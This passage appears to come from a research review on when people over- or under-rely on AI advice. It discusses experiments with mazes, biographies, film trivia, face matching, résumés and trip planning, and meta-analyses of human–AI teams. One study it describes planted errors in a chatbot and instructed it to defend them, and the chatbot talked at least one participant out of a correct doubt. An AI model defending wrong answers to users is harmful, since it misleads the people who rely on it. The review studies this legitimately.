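An explanation of the AI's answer can change whether people accept the answer without checking it, but only if it makes checking easy. When the task is easy, people can solve it about as quickly as they can check the explanation, so the explanation saves them little effort. When the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check, people can catch the AI's errors without doing most of the work themselves. When the task is hard and so is checking the explanation, people have no more reason to stop accepting the answer than they had without it.

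Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main trials without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

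#### Larger mazes and highlighted paths

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and half also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

When the path was not highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the second premise predicts. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. In an unplanned analysis, it also raised accuracy in hard mazes.

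This fits the account because solving a 10 × 10 maze takes little more effort than following a highlighted line. In a 50 × 50 maze, a person working alone may explore many dead ends, while someone checking the AI's path only has to look for where it crosses a wall. The result for medium mazes was in the same direction as the result for hard ones but was too uncertain to count as an effect, so the benefit may grow gradually with maze size.

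#### Paths that are harder or easier to check

The second study replaced the highlighted path with a written one, such as "left, up, right, up". The written path contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions with written paths than with highlighted ones, in both medium and hard mazes. A written path did no better than a suggestion alone.

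The 170 people who saw written paths joined after the first study, and the researchers compared them with its participants, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison. Still, the result suggests that providing an explanation is not enough on its own to reduce over-reliance.

A small third study made errors in hard mazes even easier to spot. The highlighted path stopped when it reached a wall for 16 people, and turned blue after crossing one for another 15. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few participants, the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions may not be zero, but people did not follow the AI just because it made a suggestion.

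#### Paying people to be right

These results could reflect ability instead of choice. People may accept more wrong suggestions in large mazes because they cannot solve them. The fourth study tests this better. Its 114 participants attempted hard mazes and earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they stood to earn more. The mazes were equally hard at both pay rates, so participants could have caught some of the errors they accepted at the one-cent rate. When an AI is wrong about one time in five, a check that catches every error is worth about 10 cents per maze at the high rate and a fifth of a cent at the low one, and few people would search a 50 × 50 maze for a fifth of a cent.

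The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Seventy-six participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

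### How far the maze results extend

A highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because a person can use it to prove the AI wrong. Most AI explanations show which parts of a case influenced the answer, and a person can fully understand one and still not know whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of this more common kind and found almost the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each subject's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested a profession, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the suggestion. On easy biographies, the highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong suggestions than people without.

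The two studies made their tasks hard in different ways. One used larger mazes, which take more work but still have one clear solution. The other used biographies that take no longer to read but seem to fit more than one profession. A highlight on the word "patients" may explain why the AI chose "surgeon", but it does not help a reader decide between "surgeon" and "physician". More effort would not help much either, so the cost-benefit account explains less about reliance on tasks of this kind.

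The timing of the advice also matters. In the maze studies, people saw the AI's suggestion from the start and could avoid solving the maze at all. In the trip-planning experiment, participants had already chosen a route before they saw the advice, so accepting it saved them only the effort of checking. Avoiding that effort could still explain why they chose so quickly afterwards. But falling self-confidence seems to better explain why they gave up an answer they had already worked out, unless they put less effort into the first answer because they knew help was coming.

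### When relying more is the right response

Both explanations describe people responding sensibly, at least in part, to a harder task. This is a serious objection to treating the extra reliance as a fault, because people should follow the AI more if their own accuracy falls faster than the AI's.

Suppose a person gets 90% of simple questions right and 50% of hard ones, the AI gets 70% right on both, and their mistakes are independent.

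| Out of 100 questions | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | 27 | 15 |
| AI right, person wrong | 7 | 35 |
| Correct if the person always keeps their answer | 90 | 50 |
| Correct if the person always follows the AI | 70 | 70 |

A person who can't tell which advice is wrong should keep all their own answers on the simple questions and follow all the advice on the hard ones. Their RAIR would then rise from 0 to 1, while their RSR would fall from 1 to 0 and their accuracy from 90% to 70%. Under the 2024 argument, these changes together would be a sign of excessive reliance, but here they result from making the best available choice at each level of difficulty. Refusing the advice on the hard questions would lose the person another 20 correct answers.

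People can accept a lot of wrong advice and still rely on the AI too little. Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the hard cases where they disagree. They give up about half of the right answers they had when the AI was wrong, which looks like serious over-reliance. Yet they get only 60% of the questions right, when following every recommendation would have given them 70%.

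Something similar may have happened in the trip-planning experiment. If participants planned as well as those in the follow-up, their own routes were a better default than the AI's for simple trips but a worse one for trips of medium complexity. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its route 18% of the time on simple trips and 26% of the time on medium ones, a small change in the right direction.

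*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same kind of shortfall on a difficult task. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it was about that accurate on these questions, participants got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by accepting every answer. The gap is large, although the study was small (its test statistics imply about 27 participants).

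### What would make the extra reliance excessive

The over-reliance rate covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong, so a higher rate on hard tasks is not enough to show that people rely on AI too much. Researchers also need to know how well people do on the same hard questions without help. If people do worse overall with the AI's advice than without it, the extra reliance has done more harm than good.

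Zhang and colleagues had participants classify some biographies without the AI first, to measure how often people chose the AI's wrong answer on their own. They needed this baseline because people's answers vary more on hard biographies, and some will match the AI's mistake by coincidence. Seeing the AI's suggestion made people more likely to choose that wrong answer at every level of difficulty. But the analysis included only biographies on which the AI was wrong, where its advice could hardly help. The AI was right on about 74% of the biographies that participants judged with its help, and the benefit there may have outweighed the harm.

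People can also rely on AI too much on some questions even if following all its advice beats ignoring it. Suppose the person who gets 50 of 100 hard questions right feels sure about 30 of them and gets 27 of those right, but gets only 23 of the other 70 right. Following the AI only on the 70 doubtful questions would give about 76 correct answers, compared with 70 for following it on all 100. Evidence that people give up answers they have good reason to feel sure about would therefore be a sign of over-reliance, which average accuracy can hide.

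Another test would make the AI worse on hard questions too. If its accuracy fell from 70% to 40% while the person's fell from 90% to 50%, the person should keep their own answers at both levels. People who react only to difficulty would still follow the AI more on hard questions, while people who compare its ability with their own would not, provided they had seen how well it did on each kind of question. Ha and colleagues' AI got worse in the hard version of their task, but it was probably still a faster way to find relevant posts than browsing, so their result does not show which kind of reasoning people used.

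Whether reliance is excessive also depends on whether the effort of checking is taken into account. If checking would earn a participant only a fifth of a cent, accepting a wrong suggestion is reasonable by the participant's own standard, even though the researchers count it as a poor decision. The two standards differ most when the mistake harms someone else. A radiologist who skips a tedious check saves time, but the patient suffers if the AI has missed a tumour.

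## Why wrong advice goes unnoticed in complex tasks

The third premise of the 2024 argument is that people do not recognise wrong advice when a task is complex. A rise in over-reliance alone cannot prove this, because the claim is about whether people can tell wrong advice from right. The evidence in the trip-planning experiment was a fall in RSR, which the scoring may have exaggerated. Other studies show more clearly how people catch an AI's errors, and they find that people miss many errors even in simple tasks.

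### What a person needs to notice an error

A person can notice wrong advice in three ways. It may conflict with their own answer. They may be able to check it without redoing the whole task. Or something about the advice or the case may look wrong, such as a muddled explanation or an unusual input.

People answer complex questions less accurately, so a conflict between their answer and the AI's is a weaker sign that the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, a person gets 90% of simple questions and 50% of hard ones right, while the AI gets 70% right on both. The AI therefore makes 30 errors in 100 questions of either kind. The person's own answer conflicts with 27 of those errors on simple questions, but with only 15 on hard ones. On the other 15 hard questions, both make the same mistake, so the person has no reason to suspect the advice.

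The AI is also wrong in a smaller share of the conflicts on hard questions (15 of 50) than on simple ones (27 of 34). Someone who takes every conflict as an AI error will therefore usually be right on simple questions but usually wrong on hard ones.

Complexity makes advice harder to check in some tasks but not in others. In the house-hunting study, people could check a suggested house without searching all the listings. But someone planning a trip who wants to confirm that a route is the best of ten has to evaluate the other nine, which means redoing nearly the whole task. In tasks like this, each added feature makes both the task and the check longer.

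Complexity may also hide warning signs, because someone with twelve features to consider has less attention left for the one that looks odd.

### Adding features

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where an AI goes wrong. Participants played a game in which an AI judged whether each object on an assembly line was defective. Accepting the AI's judgement earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could instead press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. At these rates, accepting paid off only when the AI was more than 80% likely to be right.

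Participants could not judge the objects themselves, because the game generated the rule for defects at random. They had to learn from feedback which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles. One participant learned to override Marvin on small red circles and then lost money on small blue ones. This participant worked out that colour made no difference only after another mistake on a red circle.

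Scores generally fell as participants saw more features, probably in part because they had more possible patterns to rule out. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-feature patterns such as "small circle", and six features allow 60. Scores also fell when Marvin's errors followed two patterns instead of one. When Marvin made some errors outside the pattern and got some cases inside it right, participants barely improved with practice.

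The score doesn't measure missed errors alone, because participants also lost money by pressing the button when Marvin was right. Each condition had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter. The result applies best to people who use the same AI repeatedly and find out when it was wrong. In the trip-planning experiment, the AI's one error fell on a random trip, so participants had no pattern to learn. But the game suggests that an AI can be easier to supervise if its errors are regular, even if they are strange. Anthis and colleagues make a similar point about calculators, which people use without hesitation even though a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's.

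*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features in the model instead. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models both valued an extra bathroom in New York at $350,000, so they greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

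The number of features in the model had no strong effect on how well people corrected this mistake. This is weak evidence about task complexity, though, because extra features made the model more complex, but every participant still saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the last experiment they gave half of the participants a message pointing out that the combination was unusual. The message moved people's estimates further from the model's, and seeing the formula no longer had a clear effect. Participants evidently knew enough about housing to doubt the price once the message drew their attention to the bathrooms.

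The formula also made no clear difference in the third experiment, where people priced all the apartments before hearing about the model. Making an estimate first may have led them to look at each apartment more closely. Seeing that estimate again when they made their final one may also have kept them from moving towards the model's price. Participants in the trip-planning experiment also answered first, so distraction by the AI's explanation may account for less of what they missed.

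### Questions that people could not answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

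In Study 1a, some participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used stored answers. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know".

| | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
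|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

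People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when the AI was available, whether or not they had to ask for its answer. Across the unpaid groups in the last three studies, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, measured only in Study 2, was higher with the AI, at 75.9 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.6 without it.

Some people who used the AI gave up, or never worked out, correct answers they could have reached alone. In the unpaid part of Study 3, about 40% of answers were wrong without the AI and 87% with it. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right.

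Payment helped a little. In Study 3, people who could gain or lose money asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They may have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without the AI had the same incentive to do that, and payment did not raise their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4. It seems more likely that paid participants overrode the AI more often.

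Most of the effect remained. At the rates in Study 3, paid participants with the AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no clear sign of this in any of the three studies.

The researchers argue that following advice this bad cannot be sensible delegation, but the participants did not know how the questions had been chosen. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and a person could reasonably expect an AI to be that accurate. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the other five, so people who used one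 of these models in the same way would probably have gained.

The experiments measure how easily wrong advice misleads people, not whether they rely on AI appropriately. Almost none of the advice was right, so a person who rejected all of it would have seemed good at spotting bad advice. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the AI's, so nobody can calculate their RSR.

The experiments also did not compare simple tasks with complex ones. The questions were hard, but each was about a single detail and took one step to answer. People can evidently miss many errors even when a task is not complex in Wood's sense, if they don't know the answer and can't easily check it.

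### How people who catch errors behave

The film studies recorded people's answers but little about how they reached them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. The researchers then grouped similar stretches of activity and looked for patterns associated with keeping or correcting the errors.

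People who kept fewer of the chatbot's errors often read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the survival task, they tended to read its answer once and then rank the items themselves, while people who kept more errors went back to it for each item. In the trip task, people who kept more errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text.

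One group of nine people suspected that the chatbot was wrong but still accepted what it said. They paused and questioned it, asking, for example, how there could be air on the moon. One participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Their doubts were a useful warning, but asking the chatbot was a poor way to check them because the researchers had told it to stand by its errors.

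The link between frequent pasting and uncorrected errors is largely circular, because a person who pastes a faulty paragraph without editing it keeps its errors. Reading the task first is more informative, because it happens before any advice appears and fits the idea that people catch errors by having an answer of their own. But the study is only correlational. Liu and colleagues point out that the 15-minute limit, the difficulty of the tasks, low motivation or a lack of expertise could each explain the hurried behaviour. People who know more about a subject may both read more carefully and spot more mistakes.

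### Wrong predictions about faces

Wrong advice also misleads people when they match faces, a task with only one decision and no long list of features. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether both were of the same person. A face-recognition model that was about 93% accurate also gave an answer for each pair.

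In the first experiment, 94 people performed 19.3% better when the model was right than when it was wrong. With wrong predictions, they did worse than they did overall without the model. In the third experiment, 75 people performed 29.2% worse with wrong predictions than with right ones. Adding a score for how similar the faces were, which might have exposed doubtful cases, helped people only when the prediction was right.

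The researchers also found lower sensitivity on trials with wrong predictions. Sensitivity here measures how well people told matching faces from different ones, not how well they judged the advice. People who tend to follow the model's predictions will score higher when the predictions are right and lower when they are wrong, even if the predictions don't change how the faces look to them. The lower sensitivity therefore confirms that people followed wrong predictions, but does not show that the predictions changed what they saw.

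The wrong predictions were the model's real mistakes and involved only 14 of the 192 pairs in the first experiment. Pairs that a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so some of the drop might have occurred without any advice.

With a model this accurate, a good policy often means missing some errors. Kokje and colleagues cite error rates of 10–20% for people matching faces in good conditions, so someone who cannot tell which of the model's predictions are wrong should usually accept them all.

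### Could the AI warn people?

If people can't tell which answers to doubt, the AI's own ratings of question difficulty might help them. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate economics problems and, in a separate step, had them rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

The ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.185.

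| Model's rating of the problem | Share of cases | Correct | Correct with an irrelevant passage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 26% | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 29% | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 28% | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 17% | 38% | 32% |

If a system warned users about every problem in the hardest group, most of its warnings would be justified, since 62% of the answers there were wrong. But they would cover only about 27% of all wrong answers on the original problems. Extending the warnings to the next group would catch about 55% of the errors by flagging 45% of the problems, which is not much better than flagging at random.

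Akimitsu also tested the models with an added passage that looked relevant but was not needed (last column). Across all the models, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, and the loss was largest on problems the models had rated easy. The models also rated the versions with the passage slightly easier than the originals, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). A user who relied on the ratings would therefore have been least careful on the problems where accuracy fell most.

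The wrong answers did not look careless either. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the models gave one 93% of the time without the passage and 92% with it. The final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 86% of responses without the passage and 85% with it. Akimitsu concludes that detecting the errors requires something outside the response, such as an independent solver. This may be slightly too strong, because the reasoning was wrong more often and an economist might have found the faulty step. But finding it would again require a reader who could do much of the problem alone.

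The study had no human users, so it cannot show how people would respond to such warnings. A model's confidence in a finished answer might also be a better guide than a rating made before solving the problem.

### Complexity, expertise or effort

If people missed wrong advice because they lacked expertise, professionals should catch more errors than novices. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human-resources employees judged whether job applicants met a list of criteria. Each person reviewed 16 résumés, and 75% of the advice was correct.

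Human-resources employees fared no better than students. With wrong advice, their accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 68.2% for employees who received no advice. The corresponding figures for students were 57.6% and 68.2%. But this is a poor test of expertise, because without advice the employees were no more accurate than the students. Their experience had not given them better answers of their own to set against the AI's. (Half of the students also had some experience of human-resources work.)

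These experiments also included right advice, so their results roughly show how well participants could tell right advice from wrong. Among students, right advice corrected about 14% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and wrong advice spoiled about 16% of those that would otherwise have been right. Among employees, the figures were 10% and 18%. Participants in these two experiments therefore seem to have switched answers almost regardless of whether the advice was right, although most would have kept a right answer despite wrong advice. Participants in the other three experiments did slightly better, with right advice correcting 16–26% and wrong advice spoiling 13–15%. These figures are net changes between groups with and without advice, so they leave out any switches that cancelled out.

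People rated wrong advice lower on average, so some participants detected it. But those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed right advice rated theirs. Cecil and colleagues conclude that the people who followed wrong advice did not realise it was wrong.

People miss some errors because they don't try hard enough, but this mainly applies where they are able to check the advice. Higher pay led people in the maze experiments to catch more errors, because anyone willing to search could find the right exit. In the film experiments, trying harder could not help people with details they had never noticed, and payment recovered at most about a third of the accuracy lost with the AI. The stakes were only 10 cents a question, so larger ones might have recovered more.

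Of the possible explanations, complexity itself has the weakest direct support. People also missed errors in simple tasks about films and faces, and the apartment experiments did not vary how many facts people had to consider. Bansal and colleagues found lower scores when there were more features, but in a game where nobody could work out the answer. The best overall explanation is that people lack expertise in a narrow sense, meaning that they can't answer or check the particular question, whatever their job or training. Complexity matters largely because it reduces this ability, and effort determines whether people use the ability they have left.

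This also fits trip planning, where people in the follow-up were much less accurate on their own with eight features than with four. A training study could test whether complexity does any further harm. People would practise twelve-feature trips until they were as accurate, and as confident in their routes, as beginners planning four-feature trips. If they still gave up more right answers than the beginners when the AI was wrong, the number of features would itself be increasing over-reliance.

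## What misplaced reliance does to human performance

How much accuracy people lose by following wrong AI advice or rejecting right advice depends on how well they would have done otherwise, so counting these errors isn't enough to measure the loss. Researchers compare results with three baselines: the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. Whether a result counts as a gain or a loss can depend on which baseline they use.

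### Three baselines for the trip-planning result

Measured against the AI alone, participants in the trip-planning experiment gained on simple trips and lost on the more complex ones.

The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it could not show whether the AI helped or harmed its users. The unaided first answers in the follow-up experiment with pairs allow a rough estimate of the AI's effect.

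| | Four features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (follow-up) | 76% | 55% |
| AI alone | 67% | 67% |
| Person with AI (original experiment) | 79% | 58% |
| Best possible combination | 92% | 85% |

The last row describes an imaginary planner who picks the right route whenever either the person or the AI has found it, assuming their mistakes are independent.

On these figures, the AI added about 3 points at both levels. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of 3 to 4 points for this difference, so the AI may have helped a little, made no difference or done slight harm. People scored 13 points below the best possible combination with four features and 27 points below it with eight, though nobody could close those gaps completely.

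The baseline also determines which error counts as a loss. In a two-stage decision, people can fall below their own unaided accuracy only by giving up right answers. Someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would match its accuracy, so people can do worse than the AI only by rejecting right advice. With eight features, participants were about 9 points less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected right advice on at least that share of all trips. Over-reliance may also have led them to give up correct answers, but it cannot explain why they did worse than the AI.

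### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the results, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. By late October 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

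Both syntheses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means people and AI together did better than the baseline.

| Baseline | 2024 synthesis (95% interval) | 2026 synthesis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

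On average, then, people did better with AI's help, but using whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, would have worked better still. This second comparison probably makes the combinations look a little worse than they were. Every experiment measures performance with some error, so picking the higher of two scores tends to overstate how good the better one is.

Results from individual experiments also varied widely around the averages. In the 2024 synthesis, human–AI combinations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). On tasks where people chose between fixed options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better, but the difference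 could have been due to chance (*g* = 0.19).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may explain the result for birds, where people could not have reached 90% without choosing well between their own answers and the AI's. The result for hotel reviews can be explained without it, because people who often keep their own answers will have an accuracy between what they achieve working alone and what the AI achieves, even if they are no worse than anyone else at judging advice.

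The 2026 synthesis does not appear to repeat the clear gain from combining people with AI when people were better than the AI. Combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better, but only slightly when people were better. In that second case, the improvement over people alone is also the improvement over the better of the two, so it too is small.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer synthesis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that people improved with an AI's help, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. The automated method also adds some uncertainty, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

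The experiments may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to discover whether they were overriding the AI too often. Only ten papers had conditions that told participants the right answer. In those conditions, human–AI combinations did somewhat better relative to the stronger of the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12 compared with −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

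### Pairs who disagreed with the AI

The follow-up to the trip-planning experiment fits poorly with the idea that complexity simply makes people rely on AI too much. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju put 256 people into pairs and gave each pair three trips to plan, with either four or eight features and either exact or uncertain information. Each person first chose one of ten routes alone. The partners then compared their choices in a chat, saw the AI's recommendation and agreed on a final route. The AI was again right on two of the three trips.

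| | Four features | Eight features | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual first answers correct | 76% | 55% | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers correct | 79% | 62% | 91% | 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 56% | 51% | 65% | 43% |

Both complexity and uncertainty made pairs less accurate. The dissertation's summary also links both to more disagreement with the AI, but the effect was statistically significant only for uncertainty, not for the number of features (*p* = 0.06). Agreement did not rise with either one, although it should have if pairs simply deferred to the AI when trips got harder.

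Pairs with uncertain information did much worse than the AI. If agreement refers to their final routes, they accepted the AI's recommendation on 43% of trips, although it was right on 67%. Even if every recommendation they accepted was right, they rejected right advice on 24% of all trips, which accounts for nearly half of their wrong answers. Pairs with exact information also disagreed with the AI on about a third of trips, but they were right 91% of the time, so most of their disagreement was justified.

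Final answers were more accurate than individual first answers in every condition. The improvement was larger on complex trips with eight features (7 points) than on simple trips with four (3 points), and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement can't all be attributed to the AI, because partners talked before they saw its advice and one may have persuaded the other to correct a mistake. Separating the two effects would have required a group of pairs without an AI. Still, the larger gain on complex trips gives no sign that advice did more harm there.

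Pairs with uncertain information also took longer to decide after the AI's advice appeared, at 108 seconds compared with 91. People who planned alone in the original experiment chose a final route within about twenty seconds. Having to agree with a partner may have made people examine the advice more closely, so the result for pairs does not rule out over-reliance among individuals. It also does not rule out an increase in both errors. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not report how often pairs gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

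### Frequent errors and costly errors

Following wrong advice lowers a person's performance only when they would have been right without it. Suppose someone accepts every answer from two AI systems, each on a different set of 100 questions. The first system is wrong on 50 questions, 10 of which the person would have got right alone. The second is wrong on 15, 12 of which the person would have got right alone. With the second system, the person follows wrong advice less than a third as often but loses 12 correct answers instead of 10.

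*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) reports a computer simulation that shows a similar separation between how often people over-rely and how much their choices harm them. In it, 400 simulated people each worked through 100 tasks. They could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking it, or check it. Checking took effort but was the only way to learn for certain how good the answer was.

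Biswas measured over-reliance by how often people accepted bad answers without checking them, counting a wrong answer fully and a partly right one as half. Biswas also measured regret, the expected payoff people lost by not choosing the best of the three actions. Payoffs accounted for the effort each action required.

| | Over-reliance | Regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.932 |
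| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 | 0.843 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.816 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.519 |

Regret was highest when people used a good AI on hard tasks, although over-reliance was highest when they used a poor AI on hard tasks. Biswas explains that people with the poor AI lost less by accepting its bad answers because they would also have done badly alone. People with the good AI almost always deferred to it. When they disagreed with it and their own answer was better, they kept their answer only 4.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for people with the poor AI.

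The two scores can also differ because some over-reliance is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of an AI's answers are right, 10% are partly right and 10% are wrong, and that checking them takes more effort than it is worth. Someone who accepts every answer has an over-reliance score of 0.15 but no regret, because they could not have done better with any other policy.

The size of the highest regret figure is hard to explain, though. Answers were scored from 0 to 1, and people with the good AI had an accuracy of 0.843 on hard tasks, so perfect answers would have gained them only about 0.16. Wasted effort would have to account for the remaining 0.28, but the penalty for checking was at most 0.20 per task. The ranking is therefore best treated as an illustration that the most frequent errors may not be the most harmful, not as an estimate of how much people lose.

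### What changes as AI gets more accurate

A more accurate AI changes the balance between errors of over-reliance and errors of under-reliance. Suppose a person answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and overrides the AI's advice on a random 100 of them.

| AI accuracy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 660 |
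| 90% | 90 | 90 | 820 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 860 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 892 |

If people keep overriding an AI at the same rate as it improves, they make slightly more mistakes by rejecting right advice, while mistakes from following wrong advice nearly disappear. At 70% accuracy, most of their mistakes come from following wrong advice, but at 99%, more than nine in ten come from rejecting right advice. People can avoid this by overriding less often as the AI gets better.

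Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found that people adjusted too little. They reanalysed 2,199 answers from 315 online workers in an experiment with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and answered again.

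Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with an AI's help. Whether workers with AI help did better than the AI alone depended on the model.

| | AI alone | Worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers with GPT-4o would have done better by accepting all its answers. For workers with Llama, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they went with its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question to choose the answer more likely to be correct. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy to 87.7%.

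The same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points. Workers could read the model's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. Their judgement evidently helped with Llama, the weaker model, but with the stronger model any benefit was smaller than the loss from rejecting correct advice.

Kong and colleagues also developed a mathematical model of how a better AI could make people less accurate. It treats a decision as a weighted sum of evidence:

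Combined evidence = person's evidence + *β* × AI's evidence

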